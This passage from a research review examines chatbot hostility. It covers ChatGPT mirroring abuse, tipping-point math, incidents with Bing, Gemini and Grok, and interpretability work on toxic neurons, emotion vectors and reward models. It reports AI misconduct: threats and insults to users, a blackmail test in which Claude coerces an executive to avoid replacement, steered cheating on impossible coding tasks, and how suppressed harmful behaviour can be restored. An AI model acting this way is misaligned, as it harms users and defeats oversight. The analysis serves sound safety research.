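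ChatGPT also wrote lines for both sides. In the third dispute, it gave the driver the line "Say that again you speccy little gobshite" and his opponent the threat about keying the car. It explained the lines as if annotating a scene. In one explanation, it listed two options for the character C, to escalate or to justify himself, and described his reply as typical "street-level moral policing". It sometimes asked for confirmation that the material was for an academic project, so its safety training was still having some effect.

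Tantucci and Culpeper were most concerned when ChatGPT was ruder than the real person. A woman who joined the third dispute had said "Excuse me" and "Could you move please?" ChatGPT wrote her line as "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone." This may only be a wrong guess, since most human readers would also expect the next speaker to be angry after a page of threats and obscenities.

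The study extends Ouyang and colleagues' finding with InstructGPT that a model can still write abuse after preference training when the context calls for it. It provides much less evidence about what happens when someone abuses the model itself. Tantucci and Culpeper cite an experiment closer to that situation, in which Quan and Chen (2025) sent ChatGPT impolite prompts. The replies became less engaged than usual, but not clearly impolite. Nobody seems to have compared how a model responds to the same abusive sentences when they are aimed at a character and when they are aimed at the assistant.

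The study probably tested GPT-4o, although its abstract calls the model "ChatGPT 4.0", which could also mean GPT-4. Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* that an OpenAI spokesperson identified the model as GPT-4o. The version number given in the paper, 1.2025.203, is consistent with this because it has the format of a ChatGPT app release from July 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model.

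OpenAI replied that this model is no longer available. The company added that it had updated its default systems, made its model more reliable in long conversations and introduced reminders for users to take breaks. The model's retirement limits how far the study's findings apply to chatbots in late 2026. But OpenAI did not say that a newer model would respond differently to the same prompt, and break reminders change the user's behaviour rather than the model's.

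### A formula for the turning point

Two physicists at George Washington University have tried to calculate when a conversation with a language model will turn bad. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) derived a formula for a single attention head, one of the small units a model uses to combine information from different parts of a text. Johnson and Huo (2026) extended the formula to complete models in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. *Patterns* published the work on 8 October 2026, as reported in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

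A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Attention compares vectors by their dot product, which is larger when they point in similar directions and when they are long. Let **A** be the vector for a user's prompt, **B** the average vector for good replies and **D** the average for bad ones. Johnson and Huo treat the whole model as one attention head, which blends everything written so far into a context vector **c**. It then continues with good or bad text depending on whether **B** or **D** has the larger dot product with **c**.

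At the start, **c** is just the prompt. If **A**·**D** is larger than **A**·**B**, the reply is bad from the first word. Otherwise the model begins with good text. After *n* pieces of it, leaving out a scaling constant, the context vector is proportional to

$$e^{\mathbf A\cdot\mathbf B}\,\mathbf A \;+\; n\,e^{\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf B}\,\mathbf B$$

Bad text takes over once **c**·**D** exceeds **c**·**B**. Solving for *n* gives the tipping point:

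$$n^*=\frac{\mathbf A\cdot(\mathbf B-\mathbf D)\;e^{\mathbf A\cdot\mathbf B}}{\mathbf B\cdot(\mathbf D-\mathbf B)\;e^{\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf B}}$$

rounded up to a whole number. If **B**·**B** is larger than **B**·**D**, good text reinforces itself and the switch never comes. In a longer conversation, the numerator becomes a sum with one term for each earlier piece of text.

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with vectors of two numbers: **A** = (0.4, −0.3), **B** = (0.8, 0) and **D** = (0.9, 0.5). If the conversation so far consists of the prompt given twice, the formula predicts the switch after two pieces of good text. With two extra remarks at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards the bad replies, the switch comes after one piece. If the remarks are at (−0.2, −0.2) instead, it comes after four.

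On this account, a user's insults could hasten a hostile reply, and calming remarks could delay it. According to Neural Intel Podcast's *AI Jekyll-Hyde Tipping Point Formula*, the 2025 version led to the conclusion that politeness in prompts makes no significant difference. The two ideas are compatible, because a "please" whose vector favours neither kind of reply would barely change the result, while an insult might strongly favour one of them.

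### How well the formula does

Johnson and Huo (2026) ran the main test in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, using seven open models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters and three loaded questions: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" They computed **B** and **D** for each question from six good phrases and six bad ones. They let the model write one token, applied the formula, and checked whether bad content came immediately or later. The formula was right in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 excluding two that were too close to call.

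This result is less impressive than it sounds, because bad content came immediately in most cases. In the earlier version of the test, with six models, always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13 of 18 cases. The formula was right in 16, which is an encouraging but small improvement. Johnson and Huo report this baseline, but their significance test compares the formula with a coin flip.

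The method also mishandles negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so their vectors are close together and the method mistakes the denial for the false claim. A monitor for aggression built this way might confuse "I would never hurt you" with a threat.

The choice of models matters more for RLHF. All seven are base models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, in various sizes. The results show that a model can slide into bad content without preference training, which nobody doubted, but they don't show how preference training changes the slide. Johnson and Huo argue that RLHF can move **B** and **D** far enough apart to prevent a switch on particular prompts but can't remove the competition between them, so a new subject or a hostile prompt could bring the switch back. This is a reasonable description of suppression, but the same competition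 exists between any two things a model can write, so it would exist even in a model that knew what an insult was but had no tendency to attack anyone.

Johnson and Huo rely on other people's results for commercial chatbots, whose internal vectors are not public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots in a study published in March 2026, using conversations that escalated towards planning an attack. Eight helped in more than half of their responses. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 31 per cent for Claude to 100 per cent for Perplexity, and Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. Johnson and Huo believe their mechanism operates in all ten chatbots. But these figures measure help with violence rather than aggression towards the user, and the formula doesn't explain why one company's product helped three times as often as another's, which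 is presumably due to differences in training and product design.

Their largest dataset comes from Stanford researchers and covers 207,443 chatbot turns in conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds of an undesirable turn were 4.7 times as high when more of the earlier conversation had been undesirable, and 2.7 times as high when the user's last message was undesirable. The length of the conversation made no measurable difference. This test uses labels on the messages and doesn't compute the vectors, so it supports the general idea more than the formula. A sample this small, made up only of people who reported harm, also can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary users.

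Johnson and Huo argue that no competing account predicts this pattern. The Bayesian argument of Wolf and colleagues comes close, because neutral text has no effect there either, however long it is. The two accounts differ on civil replies, which help keep the model civil in Wolf and colleagues' analysis but can push it towards a hostile reply in Johnson and Huo's formula if **B**·**D** is larger than **B**·**B**. One could test this on a chat model by adding civil replies to an abusive conversation and checking whether the next reply becomes more or less hostile.

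### Four incidents

Chatbots have also sent people hostile replies without any researcher involved. The cause of each incident matters as much as what the chatbot wrote, because a hostile reply can come from poor preference training, a change to the instructions that a company adds to every conversation, or how the company set up the product.

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers in February 2023. Within days, users posted conversations in which it scolded or threatened them. When one user corrected it about the current year, it told him that he had not been a good user. It described a student who had published its hidden instructions as a potential threat. Microsoft said that chat sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke it into a tone the company hadn't intended, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. It then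 limited sessions to five turns without changing the model. If Gwern is right that this model was never trained with RLHF, the episode looks more like what happens without it.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. He had been using it for homework about the problems of ageing adults, and its earlier answers had been ordinary. Google called the response nonsensical, said that it broke the company's policies, and said that it had acted to prevent similar ones. But the message was coherent and addressed to the reader. Reddy hadn't insulted the model, and Google didn't mention any changed instruction. Of the four incidents, this one is the most likely to have been a failure of training, and of whatever filter should have caught the output. Training with a finite reward can make such messages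 rare but not impossible.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", attacked people over Jewish-sounding surnames and described sexual violence against a named user. A few days later xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model, not the underlying model itself. According to the company, the update was active for 16 hours and brought in old instructions that told Grok to tell it like it is, without fear of offending the politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. This led Grok to copy the tone of extremist posts. xAI has removed the instructions.

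If that account is accurate, changed instructions caused the outburst, but the training may also have been partly at fault. A few sentences about tone were enough to get this behaviour from a model that had already been trained as an assistant. xAI asked only for bluntness and a matching tone, unlike the offensive instruction in the InstructGPT tests. More robust preference training would have kept Grok blunt without letting it attack people.

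In October 2026 a man posted footage of himself answering every question in an AI job interview with gibberish. *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans*, a Creative Good newsletter by the technology critic Mark Hurst, reports that the interviewer's avatar scowled and said things like "This is pathetic" and "This is an absolute waste of my time." Hurst takes this as proof that companies now program machines to show contempt, but he quotes no explanation from the developer. The model could have been instructed to be strict with people who waste time, or it could have imitated an exasperated interviewer while the avatar matched its expression to the words. Hurst also mentions another AI interviewer that politely repeated the nonsense back during a similar prank a few weeks earlier. Footage can't show whether the two products differed in their models, instructions or design.

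### No rate and no cause

Famous cases don't show how often chatbots attack people. Johnson and Huo put the number of people who use these systems at over a billion a month. Suppose each has ten conversations a month and one conversation in a million contains a hostile reply. That would be 10,000 hostile conversations a month, of which the press might hear about one or two. The press might hear about just as many if the true number were a hundred times larger or smaller, because what reaches the news depends on who takes a screenshot and how shocking it is. A rise or fall in reported incidents therefore doesn't show whether training has got worse or better.

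The survey of users suggests that people abuse chatbots in a great many conversations, but it doesn't show what the chatbots wrote back. To find out, a company would have to draw a random sample of conversations in which users swore at the model and count the hostile replies. Comparing these conversations with a sample of calm ones would show how much provocation matters in practice.

Researchers also can't establish the cause of an incident from the incident alone. They would have to run the same conversation many times and change one thing at a time: the instructions, the length of the session, or the model before and after RLHF. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the hidden instructions or the old version of the model, and the developer has an interest in blaming something that is cheap to fix. The Grok incident comes closest to an experiment because xAI reported adding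 instructions to an existing model and then removing them. But xAI added the instructions together, along with other code changes, and ran the investigation itself.

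## Measurements inside the model

Chatbot incidents leave only text, which can't show whether a civil model has lost a hostile tendency or just isn't acting on it. Researchers who have a model's parameters can look for the parts that promote abusive words, compare them before and after preference training, and strengthen or weaken them to see what changes. Most of this research concerns swearing or help with dangerous requests, and little of it concerns hostility towards a person.

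### Neurons, layers and directions

A language model turns each token into a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the result with a stored vector for each token it could write, and the closest matches become the most probable next tokens.

Each layer makes two updates. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then adds the output of its neurons, of which GPT-2 medium has 4,096 in each layer. A neuron has a key vector **k**, which determines when it is active, and a value vector **v**, which is what it adds. If **x** is the token's current vector, the block computes

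$$\mathbf x \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf x+\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf v_i,\qquad m_i=f(\mathbf k_i\cdot\mathbf x)$$

where *f* lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers near zero. The number *m* is the neuron's activation. If a neuron's value vector points towards the stored vectors for insults, the neuron makes insults more probable whenever it is active.

A model can represent a concept across many neurons, so researchers also look for activation directions, which are patterns across the whole activation vector **x** that correspond to a concept. A common way to find one is to average the vectors for texts that contain the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. The dot product of **x** with this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers test whether the direction affects what the model writes by adding a multiple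 of it to **x**, which is called steering.

A direction found this way captures every difference between the two groups of texts, including unintended ones. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2026) addresses one version of this problem by keeping emotion words out of all the input texts. Any difference in activity should then come from the emotion the model is expressing rather than from the words in its input.

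### Toxic neurons that DPO left in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2 medium to study how DPO reduces toxicity. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer vectors. They took the classifier's weights as a toxicity direction and picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to it. Some of these neurons promoted swear words, while others promoted words like "arrogant" and "hypocritical", or "coward" and "shameful". Subtracting just one of the value vectors from the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

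They then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. About 6,000 pairs were enough to lower the score to 0.208 on prompts chosen to draw out extreme abuse. Given the words "You are such a piece of", the original model wrote an obscenity. After DPO, it wrote "work", followed by a claim to have been a fan for a long time.

DPO hardly changed the parameters and left the toxic value vectors practically identical, but the toxic neurons became less active. Tiny adjustments in many earlier layers added up to a shift in **x**, which then matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic neurons. They suspect that the KL penalty built into DPO spreads the change so thinly.

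To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made them easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and general language quality didn't suffer.

This is good evidence that DPO didn't delete the vectors, but weaker evidence that the *tendency* to abuse people survived. Even a model that never attacked anyone would probably contain such vectors, since it would need them to write a villain. Multiplying the keys by ten also activates the neurons in cases where the trained model wouldn't have used them. Still, editing seven of about 98,000 neurons undid the whole effect without any new training, which is hard to explain if DPO had removed the tendency.

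### A correction from four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. The team included Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier paper. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by suppressing these neurons, this should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO does.

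| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

Under a stricter definition, which counted only neurons with a toxic word among the ten tokens they promote most, the share was below 2 per cent in all three newer models.

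The rest of the effect came from small changes in activation across the whole network. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons came to contribute less to the toxicity direction, while the others contributed more. Among those that contributed less, the ones whose value vectors point towards toxicity had become less active, and the ones that point away from it had become more active. When Yang and colleagues copied only the changes in these neurons into the original models, toxicity fell about as far as it had under DPO, and further in GPT-2 and Mistral. They could also match or beat DPO without any training by shifting the activations of about half the neurons by 1 per cent in the direction that reduces toxicity, though text quality fell somewhat.

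Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful capability is "merely thinly masked", and that a small disruption anywhere in the model could bring it back. They didn't test this, and their results could also support the opposite conclusion. If no small group of neurons produces the improvement, disturbing a few neurons shouldn't undo much of it. The seven-neuron edit worked on GPT-2 medium, the model where toxic neurons explained the largest share of DPO's effect, so it may not work nearly as well on Llama or Gemma.

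Both studies measured toxic continuations of unfinished sentences, not attacks on a user. Yang and colleagues also point out that a single direction may be too simple a description of toxicity. They found that a GPT-2 neuron could point towards one kind of toxic language and away from another, so training could make a model swear less without making it less contemptuous.

### Neurons selective for "aggressive" text

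Earlier studies had found neurons specific to one language, and neurons shared between languages that matter for safety. In *SEDATE* (October 2026), Basu, Das and colleagues extended this search to aggression. They asked whether aggressive text activates the same neurons in different languages, and used those neurons to control what a model writes.

They ran each model on a collection of "aggressive" texts and a collection of harmless ones, and recorded how often each neuron was active. If a neuron's rates of activity on the two collections are $p_a$ and $p_n$, its preference for aggressive text is $q=p_a/(p_a+p_n)$, and its entropy is

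$$H=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$$

The entropy is about 0.69 if the neuron is equally active on both collections, and zero if it is active on only one. It depends only on the ratio between the two activation rates, so a neuron with rates of 90 and 10 per cent gets 0.33, and so does one with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 per cent, although it is hardly ever active. Basu and colleagues kept the neurons with the lowest entropy among those more active on aggressive text.

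They did this separately in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese, and kept only the neurons selected in all seven. These form the shared core that the method monitors while the model writes:

1. At every token, it averages the activations of the core neurons, counting negative ones as zero.
2. If the average is below a threshold, nothing happens. The threshold is set so that only 1 per cent of a sample of harmless texts exceed it.
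3. If the average is above the threshold, the method damps the core neurons by a fixed proportion, such as half. It also redirects the model by adding a direction that points from aggressive text towards harmless text. The model then chooses its next token.
4. If the average stays above the threshold for too many tokens in a row, a fixed refusal replaces the answer.

Damping alone tended to produce broken or evasive text, according to Basu and colleagues, because it weakens one tendency without supplying another.

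The tests covered both base and instruct models. The table gives the drop in the share of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe.

| Model | English (percentage points) | Six other languages (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 50.7 | 28.7 to 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 1.1 | 1.7 to 14.6 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 56.1 | 36.9 to 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 40.1 | 26.4 to 32.4 |
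| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 32.3 | 18.8 to 26.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 4.0 | 2.5 to 5.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, instruct | 3.9 | 3.9 to 10.5 |

Base models improved more than the instruct versions of Llama and Qwen, which had less room to improve because they already refused most of the requests. The method also worked in four languages, including Arabic and Korean, that were not used to choose the neurons.

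Basu and colleagues conclude that the models have a largely language-independent circuit for aggression. They define a measure of how much the neuron lists for different languages overlap, but don't report its value. The lists come from translations of the same texts, so neurons that respond to a text's subject rather than its aggression would also appear on all of them. Because the results combine damping, redirection and refusal, they don't show how much the core neurons contribute.

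The bigger problem is that the 3,745 "aggressive" texts are not necessarily aggressive. They come from TechHazardQA, a collection of hazardous requests, which can be polite and attack nobody. The harmless texts came from a language model, so some neurons may only be responding to differences in style between the two sources. The safety tests also consisted of harmful questions, and none measured whether a model insults its users.

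The side effects suggest that the neurons respond to violent subject matter as well. The method barely affected maths or reading comprehension, but it made summaries of news articles worse. Their measured overlap with human-written summaries fell by up to 7.6 points according to the paper's text, or 5.2 according to its table. Basu and colleagues attribute this to articles about violence or crime, which activate the core neurons even though summarising them is harmless. A developer who used these neurons to measure hostility would get false alarms from war reporting and might miss hostility that involves no violence, such as mocking someone's spelling.

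### One mechanism for many kinds of harmful help

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, published in April, make no claim to be studying aggression. They looked for the individual weights (single numbers among a model's parameters) that a model needs to comply with harmful requests. They collected harmful answers from models with their safeguards disabled, then scored each weight *W*:

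$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

*L* is the loss on the harmful answer, which is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability. Setting *W* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I*, so a weight with a strongly negative score supports the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues excluded every weight that was important for ordinary tasks, then zeroed the remaining weights that strongly supported the harmful answer. These made up only 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

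Removing the weights made harmful answers much rarer, even under attacks that usually defeat safety training, such as supplying the first words of a compliant answer. Removing weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, but they became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless questions about money.

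These results are relevant to whether training could remove a harmful tendency while keeping the knowledge a model needs to recognise it. When a model is asked for harmful help, producing the answer and understanding the danger seem to depend on largely different weights.

Preference training appears to create much of this separation. Orgad and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, saved at successive stages of training. Before preference training, zeroing weights worked mostly by making the model refuse, and the benefit disappeared once they disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, zeroing weights could impair harmful answers even with refusal disabled. They found no such separation in Mistral 7B Instruct, which they say lacks explicit alignment training. This may also explain why *SEDATE* helped Mistral's instruct version so much more than the others.

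So preference training changes the model internally as well as teaching it to refuse. But the weights that support harmful answers are still there afterwards, and are easier to identify than before. Even after these weights were set to zero, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, though some of the answers had the form of harmful instructions without any usable content.

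Orgad and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. Zeroing a small set of weights before narrow training on bad advice reduced the wider misbehaviour, but zeroing the weights for harmful answers did not. Complying with a dangerous request and becoming broadly misaligned therefore depend on at least partly different weights, so it would be rash to assume that either shares a mechanism with hostility towards users. Hate speech is their closest category to aggression, but the model writes that too because someone asked for it.

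### Anger and desperation in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, including "angry", "hostile", "spiteful" and "vengeful". The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, with instructions never to use the word or a direct synonym. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral dialogues, because those patterns probably had nothing to do with emotion.

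The angry direction made words like "rage" and "fury" more probable, and similar emotions had similar directions. The directions track the emotion relevant to the text at that point, whoever it belongs to, so a high anger reading may come from a furious user or a character in a story. Even when it comes from the assistant, it doesn't necessarily indicate aggression. For instance, the angry direction was active while Claude considered and refused a request to keep low-income players spending on a game with gambling-like features, and any anger in that case was on the players' behalf.

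To test whether the directions influence behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model in a scenario where it could blackmail someone. Claude plays an email assistant called Alex, which learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Adding the desperate direction at a strength of 0.05 (as a fraction of the typical length of the model's internal vectors) raised this to 72 per cent, and subtracting the calm direction raised it to 66 per cent. Subtracting the desperate direction or adding the calm one reduced it to zero.

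Anger had a less regular effect. The blackmail rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then fell, but the model didn't become less aggressive. At higher strengths, it exposed the affair to the whole company in a rage ("Let him BURN") instead of using it as leverage. Psychologists would call the blackmail proactive aggression and the outburst reactive aggression. A test that counted only blackmail would have scored the outburst as an improvement.

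Steering also changed how the model treated ordinary users. When users described unlikely beliefs, adding the anger, desperation or fear direction made replies harsher. Subtracting the calm, happy or loving direction also made replies harsher, and it reduced flattery. With calm subtracted at a strength of 0.1, Claude swore at a user who thought their paintings predicted the future, and said the user was having a breakdown. This is the closest result to hostility towards a user among the measurements inside models described here, although the researchers had to induce it by steering.

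### What post-training changed

Sofroniew and colleagues then compared Sonnet 4.5's base model with the post-trained version, measuring the same directions in both immediately before each reply. Post-training lowered the readings for outwardly expressive emotions, including spiteful and obstinate as well as playful and enthusiastic. It raised the readings for brooding, reflective, vulnerable and gloomy. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), also lists exasperated among the emotions that decreased.

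The shifts were very similar on neutral and emotionally difficult questions, with a correlation of 0.90. Training therefore seems to have made the assistant more subdued in general. If it had only taught the model to restrain itself when provoked, the change should have been concentrated in the difficult conversations. This similarity is better evidence of a changed tendency than a lower toxicity score would be, but all the prompts came from the kinds of conversation people have with assistants, so the result is untested in less familiar settings. Post-training also includes much more than RLHF, and the study can't separate the effects of each step.

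The emotion directions appear to come mostly from pretraining. The finished model can still represent spite, but the representation becomes active less readily when the assistant is about to respond. Whether that counts as suppression or removal depends on how easily provocation or further training would reverse the change, which Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test.

### Looking for anger behind a civil reply

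If penalties had taught a model to conceal hostility, researchers should sometimes find internal signs of anger while its replies stay polite. One experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues provides limited evidence on this. They wrote eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood one would expect in the reply, including a complaint that Claude's last answer had been useless and a waste of time. In all eight cases, the loving direction became much more active just before the reply. The model's response to the complaint showed calm and no sign of suppressed anger. But this was a single complaint, and much milder than some of what people write to chatbots. The directions also came from stories in which characters show their feelings, so they could miss hidden anger.

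The researchers looked for hidden emotion by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters concealed what they felt. It identified the right emotion out of 15 about 76 per cent of the time. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it rated highest had little to do with emotion, so the researchers didn't trust the classifier. They also found a direction for situations where someone stays outwardly calm when they might be expected to show anger. Claude can therefore represent a character's concealed anger, but this isn't evidence that its own politeness conceals anger.

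Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them, which is similar to Andresen's argument about the punished dog. This is still a prediction, because the study did not compare the anger readings of two copies of a model under the same abuse, one trained with a penalty on angry wording and one without.

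The study shows that an internal state can influence behaviour without leaving a trace in the text. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, steering the model from less to more desperation raised the cheating rate from about 5 to 70 per cent. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Because the desperation was induced artificially, the result doesn't show how often this happens naturally. But a scorer that read only the text would have missed the cause of the cheating, which is one reason to take internal measurements during training as well.

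## Tracking traits in preference data, reward models and training runs

Developers can check whether training encourages hostility before the model is finished. They can examine the preference pairs, the reward model trained on them, and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Most studies of this kind track harmlessness, toxicity or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Hostility that appears only when a user insults the model is harder to track, because it is rare and depends on context.

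### What the preference pairs contain

The helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues is an obvious dataset to check because Anthropic published it and other developers have used it to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. The workers who gathered the harmlessness data had no definition of harm to follow. The auditors sorted these workers' prompts into ten topics. Several concerned crime, such as theft and drugs. Others covered violence, sex, invasions of privacy, nasty pranks, and racist or otherwise offensive language, and one leftover group wasn't harmful. One worker asked the model what it would write in alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes. The pairs have no severity labels, so both kinds of prompt count equally.

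The auditors then read 4,200 of the 42,000 answers that workers had preferred as less harmful, and sorted them into three groups.

| Preferred answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: writes nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: does what the user asked, or expresses harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% |

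Workers chose the harmful answers only because the alternatives were worse, so the pairs that contain them include no good answer for a model to learn from. This may help explain why Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju found so little change in toxicity when they trained models on the same data.

The unhelpful answers are a separate problem. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that a model could, in effect, learn to fail on purpose because workers preferred answers that failed. A test for hostility would not detect this, since a model could pass by responding to every insult as if it didn't understand.

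They also found that words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, and "American" and "young" more often in the helpfulness prompts. Small models trained on the data became more overcautious for some demographic groups than for others. Something similar could happen with abuse if a model learned to treat swear words as a sign that it should refuse. It would then stay civil with a user who swears, but might not with one who is cruel without swearing.

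The auditors' list of topics doesn't include abuse of the assistant itself, though "offensive language" may cover some of it. If one conversation in a thousand contained such abuse, their sample would include about four cases and the full set about 42. Searching the prompts for insults addressed to "you" would be a better way to find them than reading at random, at least for crude insults.

### Flagging examples with persona vectors

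A text search finds only the hostility that someone thought to search for. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's internal activity instead. The method starts from a written description of a trait, such as "evil". A language model uses the description to write pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and questions that might bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Its average activations under the encouraging instructions, minus those under the discouraging ones, give an activation direction for the trait, called the persona vector **v**. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion directions in much the same way, but from stories.

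To check a training set, Chen and colleagues compare each training answer *y* with the answer *y′* that the model would have given to the same prompt *x* anyway. If **a** is the average activation over an answer and **v** has length one, the difference over *N* examples is

$$\Delta P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf a(x_i,y_i)-\mathbf a(x_i,y'_i)\big)\cdot\mathbf v$$

A large positive number predicts that training on the data will strengthen the trait. Subtracting the model's own answer makes sense because training on an insult changes a model little if it would have written the same insult anyway. The measure predicted which datasets would change a model's character and identified individual examples that a filter based on a language model's judgement had missed.

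Chen and colleagues studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Their definition of evil includes wanting to make people suffer, so it overlaps with aggression, but a vector built from instructions to be malicious may not detect an assistant that responds with hostility to repeated insults. A developer could build a more suitable vector by contrasting patient and hostile replies to the same abusive users, though it might still miss small differences. When Chen and colleagues used their vectors to predict a model's behaviour from its prompt, most of the success came from distinguishing instructions that encouraged a trait from those that discouraged it. The predictions were weaker among prompts of the same kind.

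Deleting the training examples that teach a trait may not remove it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report work at Google DeepMind on three traits of a Gemini model that had received only supervised training: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with another model's answers removed the trait but deleting the prompts did not. After the deletion, the model could still learn the trait from the rest of the data, whereas the new answers trained it to do something else instead. Negative emotion, the trait closest to anger, depended less on which model had written the answers.

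Engels and Nanda list seven possible reasons filters fail. One is that many examples show the trait too mildly for a filter to catch, and their effects add up. That seems quite plausible for hostility, which shades into impatience and then brevity. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples carry the traits. They studied supervised training data, so preference pairs might behave differently.

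### What a reward model rewards

Preference pairs affect an RLHF run only through the reward model, which may learn something other than what the labellers intended. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures of this mismatch. The study compared two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Both learned from datasets about the quality of answers and summaries, but only the later version also learned from the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's data.

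GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text in the pairs for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might come to reward by accident. The *feature imprint* is the number of points that a feature adds to a text's score when the other features stay the same. A regression estimates it:

$$r(t_i)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t_i(\tau)+\varepsilon_i$$

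Here *r*(*t*ᵢ) is the score of a text from pair *i*, and *t*ᵢ(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 otherwise. The constant αᵢ absorbs whatever the two texts of a pair have in common, mainly the prompt, and ε is the error term. The imprint is β_τ (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty).

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version, which slightly preferred harmful texts, to 2.09 in the later one, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a gap of 2.09 points with a KL coefficient of one divides the odds of a harmful answer by about eight, a fairly modest reduction for a tendency that was strong to begin with.

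*Alignment resistance* is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people rejected. It fell from 43 to 26 per cent. The paper's abstract describes the 26 per cent as a share of the pairs where GPT-4 disagreed with people, but in the body it is a share of all pairs. In the next table, "right" means the reward model agreed with the recorded human choice.

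| Before → after training on the data | Share of pairs | How often GPT-4 agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 26% | 74% |
| Right → right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong → wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right → wrong | 8% | 47% |

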